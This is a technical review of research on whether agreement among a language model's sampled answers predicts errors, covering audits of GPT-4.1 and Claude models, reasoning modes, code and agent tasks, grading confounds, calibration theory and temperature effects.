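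Some published scores differ so much that the measures themselves are probably not the cause. Wang and Zhang report an average AUROC of 0.77 for eccentricity, which measures how far the samples lie from their common centre, but Xiao and colleagues report 0.18 to 0.31. Kernel language entropy averaged 0.78 in Wang and Zhang's tests but scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five of Song and colleagues' question sets. Reversing a measure whose AUROC is consistently far below 0.5 would make it rank answers well, so the low results may come from a confusion between certainty and uncertainty in the software.

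## How well does disagreement predict error in language models?

In most recent tests, a language model's answers are more accurate when its samples agree. For some models and questions, agreement distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well, but for others the error rate is almost the same even when agreement is high. The results also depend on how the researchers graded the answers and which answer they scored.

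### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

One of the largest tests is Ding's audit of July 2026, which reuses coursework from a graduate computer science class. Fifty-three students wrote their own prompts for questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME and sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model). Several students often ran the same question, so the 394 questions produced 5,300 sets of 50 answers, or 265,000 answers.

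Each student compared two models or two prompts on the same questions. The table gives the GPQA results. The rank correlation measures how strongly higher agreement among samples was associated with a correct majority answer, and "high agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples agreed.

| Model | Average agreement share | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Questions with high agreement | Wrong among those |
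|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| Mini, compared with the full model | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| Full GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |
| Mini without chain of thought | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| Mini with chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |

Across both benchmarks, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. A low correlation doesn't by itself mean that disagreement predicts error poorly, because even a perfectly calibrated score can't reach a correlation close to 1. The error rates are easier to interpret. The full model's majority answer was wrong on 52% of all GPQA questions and on 48% of those with high agreement, so agreement gave users little more reason to trust the answer. When mini was prompted to reason before answering (chain of thought), its error rate was 42% overall and 28% on questions with high agreement.

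The full model's samples agreed more than mini's, although its majority answers were no more accurate. Its rank correlation on AIME was lower, 0.31 compared with 0.52 for mini. Correlations were generally higher on AIME than on GPQA, probably because samples agree by chance less often there.

The full model made many of the same errors no matter who wrote the prompt. On 28% of its GPQA questions, every student who ran the question found high agreement among the samples but at most 30% of them correct. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong reference answer, so the model may not have been wrong every time.

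### Prompts, option order and Claude models

Chain of thought clearly made mini more accurate, raising the share of correct samples by about 7 percentage points on both benchmarks. Its effect on the agreement signal was less certain. The rank correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, but the 95% interval for the change included zero. On AIME it rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, which could easily be chance.

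Ding also compared agreement with mini's own confidence estimates on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the average of ten stated confidence ratings, and 0.19 for the probability mini gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. Fifty questions are too few to show which signal is best, and only 39 yielded a readable confidence rating. Combining the signals gave 0.30, no better than agreement alone. Del and colleagues, however, found that adding stated confidence clearly helped with reasoning models.

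On a multiple-choice question, samples can agree on a letter rather than on the option's content. To test this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and in each of two random orders. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and the full model's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, although it should have been right 25% of the time. Some of the agreement therefore came from the options' positions.

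Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and the full model's from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain mini's drop, because each letter was correct equally often in the original order. With so few questions, some of that drop may be chance.

Ding then tested three Claude models from Anthropic on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each. The largest, Opus 4.7, had high agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and the smallest, Haiku 4.5, on 43%. As with GPT-4.1, the model whose samples agreed most was not the most accurate. Opus got 58% of the questions right and Sonnet got 63%. These figures are rough because Ding could not set the temperature and the samples were small. Opus's 36% error rate, for example, is based on only 42 questions.

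GPT-4.1 and the Claude models often gave the same wrong answer, so agreement between providers is not independent confirmation that an answer is right. Haiku and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, again with about 5 expected. Opus and GPT-4.1 did so on 6 of 12, with about 3 expected, but that difference was not statistically significant. All four models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions they shared.

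The main study has other weaknesses. The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding later repeated the comparison of mini and the full model with recorded versions, using 20 samples on each of 48 questions. The full model again had more agreement (0.89 compared with 0.82), and both were right 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's answers therefore do seem to agree more than mini's without being more accurate. Later models have overtaken GPT-4.1, so its accuracy here is not an estimate of theirs, though they could have the same problem.

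### Models with reasoning switched on and off

Ding's main study did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, with its reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights, prompt and grader the same. Althoubi drew eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (academic questions with ten options).

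| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.918 | 0.742 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.952 | 0.735 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.939 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.956 | 0.772 | 0.868 |

On MMLU-Pro, reasoning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 76% to 83% and the larger one's from 81% to 87%. The models made fewer errors, but agreement was worse at identifying the ones that remained. This may not hold generally, because agreement did better without reasoning on only three of Althoubi's five benchmarks. When Althoubi compared different models, agreement did very slightly better for the reasoning models.

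Agreement looks weaker on multiple-choice questions partly because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest, with each guess having a probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c. A perfect score would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could rank a lucky guess above an unlucky one only half the time. The AUROC therefore cannot exceed

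K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, chose the right option in 38.6% of its usable answers on GPQA. With c = 0.25, K is about 0.18, so more than half of its right answers would be guesses and the AUROC ceiling would be 0.735. Its measured AUROC of 0.605 is poor, but much closer to 0.735 than to 1.

### Computer programs

It is hard to decide when two programs agree, because very different code can do the same thing. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solve 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, a language for database queries. For each problem, each model wrote one program by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and ten more at a temperature of 1. They measured agreement as the share of the ten that another language model judged equivalent to the greedy program.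 They then ran the greedy program to see whether it was correct.

| Language | Accuracy of the five models | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 51% to 91% | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Java | 48% to 57% | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| SQL | 21% to 45% | 0.66 to 0.78 |

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that agreement is less informative for Java because its rigid structure makes the samples less varied. Another possibility is that many Java failures came from unclear instructions or faulty tests, so samples could agree on a sensible program that the tests rejected. This might also explain why the five models' accuracies differed greatly on Python but hardly at all on Java.

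When Bouchard and colleagues grouped the programs with an entailment model made for ordinary text, it put almost all of them in one group. The AUROC of semantic entropy on Python fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance, for four of the five language models.

Comparing answers more accurately helps predict error in ordinary answers too. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. They trained a model to judge whether two answers give the same fact in response to the question, regardless of wording. Their best method had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

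### Agents that work in many steps

An agent, a model that uses tools over several steps, can vary in its steps as well as its final answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where they took four or more.

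The AUROC for predicting a wrong majority answer ranged from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini, using the best measure of disagreement for each model. Question difficulty explains part of the link between disagreement and error. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, measured by the four models' average accuracy, the relationship between consistency and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

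Some differences between an agent's runs predict error better than others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks such as scheduling and data retrieval. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when their runs used similar sequences of tools and 61.2% of the time when they did not. Differences in the details passed to those tools were not clearly related to success.

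Agreement can also predict correctness on much longer tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7, eight times on each of 646 hard research questions from three benchmarks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. The agent's stated confidence at its last step scored higher on the two web-browsing benchmarks (0.85 to 0.92) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (0.74 to 0.76).

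Mehta found that stated confidence predicted error at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement. Mehta asked for one confidence rating after each run, whereas Li and colleagues' agents gave one at every step, which may partly explain why their results differ. Neither signal helps much with stopping a failing run early, because comparing answers requires several finished runs and the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through a run was no higher than 0.60.

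### Grading errors and answer length

Grading mistakes can make consistent answers look less accurate than they are. On Mehta's hardest questions, an agent's runs were consistent in 61 cases, and a grader that compared text strings marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but written differently from the reference, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". If a model writes a name the same way in every sample, but not as the reference does, such a grader will reject all the samples and the model will look confidently wrong.

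Language models used as graders also make mistakes. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025), one such grader matched human judgements on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. If the other 4.3% were random mistakes, they would distort the results in the same way as wrong reference answers, especially where true errors are rare.

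But these grading mistakes may not be random. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three model graders' verdicts on software fixes written by 35 agents with the results of running the code. The graders accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the rest, after adjustment for which problems the agents faced. This bias would make the answers that a strong model's samples agree on look more reliable than they are.

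Length is a confound because models tend to write more on harder questions. Althoubi ranked answers from shortest to longest and got an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500, not far below agreement, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found that length worked about as well as variation in answers for a small 2024 model on grade-school mathematics. Keeping the shortest 74% of the reasoning chains raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.6%. Keeping the 74% whose final answers varied least when the model completed each chain five times raised it to 65.2%.

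Measuring agreement takes several samples, whereas measuring length takes one, so agreement must predict error clearly better to justify the extra computation. Agreement does contain information that length lacks. When Althoubi removed the part of the agreement score that length could predict, the score's AUROC for Qwen3-32B without reasoning on MMLU-Pro fell only from 0.868 to 0.820.

Length can also create a false signal if the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, as Xiao and colleagues' word-overlap grading may have done. Althoubi credits this point to Santilli and colleagues (2025) and largely avoided the problem by checking only the final number or option letter.

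### Which answer to score

Some studies test whether agreement predicts errors in the majority answer, and others test whether it predicts errors in a separate greedy answer. Lamb and colleagues tried both with Qwen-2.5-7B, at two fixed temperatures and one tuned to the data. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the choice of answer changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by only about 0.01. On questions about a given passage, the difference ranged from 0.02 higher with the greedy answer to 0.07 higher with the majority answer, depending on the temperature.

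*Code-MUE* (2026) counts a programming problem as solved if any of the sampled programs passes all the tests. This measures whether the model can solve the problem at all, not whether the program a user receives will work. It can also favour disagreement, since ten different programs have more chances to pass than ten equivalent ones.

Ding correlates agreement among samples with both the share of correct samples and whether the majority answer is correct. For mini with chain of thought on GPQA, the first correlation was 0.54 and the second was 0.38. The first is higher partly by construction, because whenever the majority answer is right, the share of correct samples equals the share that agree with the majority.

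If researchers score every sample separately, the AUROC also depends on whether they compare answers to the same question or to different ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested the logit gap, a measure computed from the model's token scores. The logit gap's AUROC was 0.799 over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, but only 0.583 when both answers were to the same question. Because 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the overall AUROC mostly measures how well the logit gap identifies hard questions.

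Identifying hard questions helps in deciding which answers a person should check, but not in choosing between answers to one question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) argues that only the ranking of samples within a question predicts whether giving confident samples more weight will improve a majority vote. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and weighted voting was not significantly better than an ordinary vote in any of them.

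### The baseline of one error rate for every question

The baseline for any score should be the simplest forecast, which gives every question the same chance of being right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, that chance would be 48%, and the forecast's mean squared error would be 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25. In Ding's audit, using the agreement share as the probability gave a mean squared error of 0.42. The best case was mini with chain of thought, where the error was 0.26, still above the baseline of 0.24.

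So the raw agreement share was a worse probability forecast than giving every question the same probability, although it ranked the questions better than chance. A low error rate among agreed answers is also informative only if it is below the model's overall error rate. If a model is right on 95% of all questions, a 5% error rate where its samples agree means that agreement has added nothing.

### Answering only when the samples agree

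A system can use agreement by giving an answer only when enough samples support it and passing the other questions to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage for different agreement thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve. If agreement were unrelated to error, the curve would be flat.

Mehta's agents show what one threshold achieves. In the table, the system answers only when three runs out of three agree.

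| Model | Error rate if it answers everything by majority vote | Coverage when all three runs must agree | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.9% | 55.2% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 61.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.4% | 53.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.7% | 64.7% | 26.6% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-5 would answer about 55 and get 7 of them wrong. It would pass on the other 45, of which it would have answered about 13 wrongly and 32 correctly. The rule therefore catches about 13 of 20 errors, compared with 9 if the 45 questions were chosen at random. But a person has to check 45 answers, most of which are right.

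Requiring all five runs to agree lowered GPT-5's error rate to 9.8% but reduced coverage to 48%. All five runs repeated the remaining errors, so a stricter threshold could not remove them.

Agreement among final answers hardly helped predict Gemini's errors, since its runs often agreed on wrong answers. Agreement in the steps they took was more informative. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time on questions where its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions.

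Agreement can also save computation. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers showed a consensus cut the number of samples by 60% on average for the same error rate. Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Passing questions with low agreement from smaller models to larger ones gave an accuracy of at most 36%, while using mini for every question gave 40%.

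## Why do samples agree on wrong answers?

Repeated samples from one model differ only in the random choice of tokens. If the model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples makes the most common answer more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4, one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1. The most common answer among 50 samples is right about 23% of the time, and among 1,000 samples it is almost never right. Voting removes only the error that comes from the random draw, so any error that all the samples share remains.

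A bias shared by every member of a weather ensemble likewise adds to the error without changing the spread, so a small spread indicates a small error only if the weather model has little bias. A shared bias misleads forecasters most when the members agree. If a large ensemble always runs 1.5 °C too warm, the root-mean-square error of its mean is 1.25 times the spread when the spread is 2 °C, but about three times the spread when it is 0.5 °C.

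### How much agreement a preferred wrong answer explains

Wrong samples may agree because the model strongly prefers one wrong answer, or because something else makes the samples in a set resemble each other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues try to separate these explanations. They reuse the sets of 50 GPT-4.1 answers from Ding's audit and look only at sets with a wrong majority answer. Their agreement index is

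Γ = average agreement share in those sets / d, where d = (1 − p)/(C − 1)

Here p is the accuracy of a single sample and C is the number of possible answers. The divisor d is the share of samples each wrong answer would get if errors were spread evenly. For the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, p is 0.474 and C is 4, so d is 0.175. The index was 4.94, which means that when the majority answer was wrong, it received 87% of the samples on average.

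Zhang and colleagues then simulated sets of independent samples to see how much agreement would arise without any other link between them. They kept only the simulated sets with a wrong majority answer and computed the same index. They used two baselines:

- Even errors: on each question, the simulated samples are right as often as the real ones, and the wrong samples fall evenly on the wrong options.
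- Preferred errors: the wrong samples follow the model's preferences among wrong answers to that question, estimated from other sets for the same question.

The mechanical coverage, φ, is the index from the second baseline divided by the observed index. A φ of 0.8 means that independent samples with the model's usual preferences would agree 80% as strongly as the real samples did. The table gives results for prompts that did not ask for chain of thought.

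| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy of one sample | Agreement explained by even errors | Agreement explained by preferred errors (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 39% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 49% | 48% | 81% |
| Full GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 47% | 43% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | GPQA | 49% | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 16% | 38% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 26% | 37% | 59% |
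| Full GPT-4.1 | AIME | 12% | 34% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | AIME | 22% | 62% | 104% |

For GPT-4.1, φ ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, including the chain-of-thought prompts. For five open-weight models, it ranged from 1.00 to 1.06 across both benchmarks. The values above 1 come from estimating each preference from only three other sets. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to simulated independent samples and got nearly the same overshoot.

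We should expect a φ of 1 from ordinary repeated sampling. Samples drawn with the same prompt and separate random seeds are independent draws from one distribution, so their agreement should depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The result for the open-weight models largely confirms this.

The lower values for GPT-4.1 may arise because Ding's students each wrote their own prompts. Suppose half the prompts lead every sample to wrong answer A and the other half to wrong answer B. The samples within each set then agree completely, but the preference estimated from many sets is an even split between A and B. Fifty independent samples from an even split would have an average agreement share of only about 0.56.

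There is some evidence for this explanation. Two sets of GPT-4.1 mini samples for the same GPQA question had different majority answers 40% of the time, and 17% of the time even when at least 98% of the samples in one of the sets agreed. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the preferences varied from set to set. On AIME, it produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement, more than enough to fill the gap.

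The difference in φ could come from the models, the prompts or both, because the study used the students' varied prompts for every GPT-4.1 result and one fixed prompt for every open-weight result.

A high φ is also no reason to trust agreement. Gemma 4 31B had a φ of 1.00 on GPQA, yet when its majority answer was wrong, an average of about 93% of the samples gave that answer. The result means only that a stable preference for a wrong option can explain that agreement. It doesn't show where the preference comes from, which could be the training text, later fine-tuning or the wording of the question.

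Voting can reduce accuracy where such preferences are common. On GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 nano answered correctly in about 13% of single samples, Zhang and colleagues found that the majority answer was correct 9 percentage points less often than a single sample.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which all samples agree on a wrong answer. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all match it in meaning. They call all other errors inconsistent. They counted both kinds on trivia and science questions, using nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

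Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Comparing samples would therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors and a larger one makes 100 of each, total errors fall by half but the self-consistent share doubles from 25% to 50%. We can't tell from these totals whether models of different sizes make self-consistent errors on the same questions. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors while repeating one wrong answer on questions where the smaller model's samples disagreed.

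Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is right | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
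| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If the samples agree completely on every error in the test, those errors have the lowest possible entropy. Right answers can at best tie with them, so the AUROC should be about 0.5 or lower.

The trained classifier still separated right answers from self-consistent errors fairly well, so the model's internal activations contain information about correctness that its samples don't show. But self-consistent errors were harder for every method to detect, which suggests that the model processes many of them much as it processes right answers. These errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

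Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, suggesting common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some self-consistent errors. Suppose that on 1,000 questions it gives one answer with probability 0.95, and that this answer is wrong on 50 of them. Fifteen samples will all give that answer 46% of the time, so they would all agree on the wrong answer for about 23 of those 50 questions. Such errors indicate overconfidence only if they occur more often than the agreement among samples would imply. Whether they do depends on the model's training.

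### Why predicting text can produce calibrated agreement

A base model is trained only to predict text, not to make the share of its sampled answers that agree match its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the two can match anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily improve its predictions.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the texts that the model has to predict. Suppose that on a large group of questions the model gives its most probable answer 70% of the time, but that this answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower the probability of every wording of that answer by a factor of 6/7, bringing the total from 0.7 to 0.6. It could raise the probability of all other answers by a factor of 4/3, from 0.3 to 0.4. The average loss per question would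 fall by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the agreement share, measured with unlimited samples, is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. The result holds for any way of grouping answers, including by meaning.

The difficulty is that a language model can adjust only one token at a time. When it writes the first token, it must already allow for where the answer is likely to end up. If g is the chance that the finished answer will be the most probable one, given a particular first token, the model has to multiply that token's probability by

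(6/7)g + (4/3)(1 − g)

For example, the most probable answer to a question might be Paris. If the first token is "Paris", g is close to 1 and the factor is 0.86. If it is "Rome", g is close to 0 and the factor is 1.33. If it is "The", which could begin any answer, g is still 0.7 and the factor is 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can compute g needs only a small additional circuit to make this adjustment.

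So the model needs to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, but it doesn't need to identify the correct answer. That prediction should be possible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation, where the final answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

The argument relies on Nakkiran and colleagues' assumption that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They have proved only weaker statements. They also don't expect the whole distribution of answers to be calibrated, because matching it would require far too many separate adjustments. The theory therefore supports treating the agreement share as a probability, but not using measures that depend on the less common answers, such as semantic entropy.

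### Short answers from base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The questions covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult facts (SimpleQA). For each question, the researchers drew 50 samples at temperature 1 and compared the agreement share with the accuracy of the majority answer.

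Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Small models get more questions wrong, but their samples also disagree more. In weather forecasting terms, these ensembles have about the right spread, even though nobody designed the sampling to represent the model's likely errors.

That is compatible with self-consistent errors persisting in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted these errors only in instruction-tuned models, and even a calibrated model makes some of them.

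The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model minimises its loss by repeating it about as often as they do, so its samples will agree on the wrong answer.

As with weather ensembles, good calibration over a whole question set can hide groups of questions on which the model is overconfident. Further training would correct the overconfidence only if the model could learn to tell those questions apart from the rest.

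### Why reinforcement learning narrows the spread

Most people use models that have had further training after learning to predict text. Some of this training changes the model's incentive to vary its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a problem, and software checks the answer and rewards the model if the answer is right.

In the earlier group of questions, three possible answers are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives them in the same proportions is calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.46. A model that always gives the first answer earns 0.6. Maximising the reward therefore favours complete agreement, even though the answer is right only 60% of the time. Minimising cross-entropy favours the calibrated model, because changing its probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would roughly double the loss, from 0.90 to 1.85.

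*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that these rewards encourage a model to guess when it is uncertain. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that this training makes models too confident in wrong answers. Their analysis shows that the parameter changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

The tests of Nakkiran and colleagues fit this account. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, or under-dispersed in weather terms. The clearest comparison involved three versions of Mistral-7B:

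- The base model was fairly well calibrated.
- So was a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss.
- A version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, was much less well calibrated.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern in a controlled comparison of three methods for training Qwen3-4B on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The loss of calibration therefore seems to depend on what the training optimises rather than on further training itself.

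In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether the chat format might be the cause instead. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They used the model's probability for each option letter, which equals the share of one-letter samples that would be that letter if sampling continued without limit at a temperature of 1.

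The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models with the same plain prompt. Adding the chat format raised the instruction-tuned models' gap only to 0.22. The gap rose much more for some models than for others, from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. These gaps cover all four options, not just the most probable one, so they are not directly comparable with the calibration of the majority answer.

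*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. After it had finished, however, its confidence in each chain of reasoning identified reliable chains better than the confidence of models trained in other ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the chains tended to resemble the teacher's, which may have left good and bad ones with similar confidence.

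### Why chain of thought can widen it

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the majority answer was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it. A weather forecaster would call such an ensemble over-dispersed, because it has more spread than its errors warrant. Random slips in the working probably lead some samples to different wrong answers, which the majority vote discards.

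The theory implies that calibration can fail when the model cannot predict its final answer in advance, but it doesn't predict the direction of this error. Nakkiran and colleagues tested that condition on five sizes of Qwen2.5, each with three answer styles. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone, without any reasoning. Where the add-on predicted poorly, calibration also tended to be poor. Both were poor with chain-of-thought, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences.

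With further training and chain of thought together, the result depended on the questions.

| Model and answer style | Agreement share compared with accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | About equal | About right |
| Base, chain of thought on mathematics | Too low | Over-dispersed |
| Instruction-tuned, direct answer | Often too high | Under-dispersed |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought on GSM8K | Too low | Over-dispersed |
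| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought on OpenMathInstruct | Too high | Under-dispersed |

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models on 250 questions from each of seven science and mathematics question sets, sampling ten long answers per prompt. Agreement among the final answers was well calibrated across model families. But when the models had to name an option, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter.

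Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose six chains of reasoning end in answer A and four in answer B, and each chain makes its own answer nearly certain. The probability of the final token is then close to 1 in every sample, while the agreement share is 0.6. Müller and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but do not claim to have established it.

Their test was also easier in some respects. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. A model that consistently accepts one wrong option and rejects the other three gets two of the four judgements wrong, but it would get the whole question wrong if it had to choose one option. Judging options separately can therefore halve the error rate among unanimous answers. This may help explain the contrast with Ding's audit, where models were wrong on 20% to 50% of the GPQA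 questions with high agreement. It cannot explain the good results on arithmetic questions, which had no options.

One of Müller and colleagues' summary measures, the correlation between agreement share and accuracy across groups of answers, is also lenient. If accuracy were 60%, 70% and 80% at shares of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the correlation would be perfect even though one in five unanimous answers was wrong. Their calibration plots are better evidence because they compare agreement share with accuracy directly.

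These models could also be well calibrated because two faults cancel out, as can happen with a weather ensemble's spread-skill ratio. Reinforcement learning makes samples agree too much, while chain of thought can make them vary too much. If these effects cancel only by chance, calibration may be worse on other questions. The instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones, where agreement on a wrong answer is most likely to mislead.

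## How does decoding temperature change what disagreement shows?

Training determines how a model divides probability among possible answers, but the temperature setting can sharpen or flatten that division during sampling. If a base model's agreement share matches its accuracy at a temperature of 1, as it did in most of Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, the share will usually be too high at 0.5 and too low at 2. Because temperature changes the spread of the ensemble, a measured agreement share describes the model only at the temperature used.

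### One set of probabilities at four temperatures

Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature T = 1. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so the top answer's probability rises to 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78.

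| Temperature | Probabilities of the three answers | Chance that two samples agree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94, 0.06, 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.37 | 1.04 |

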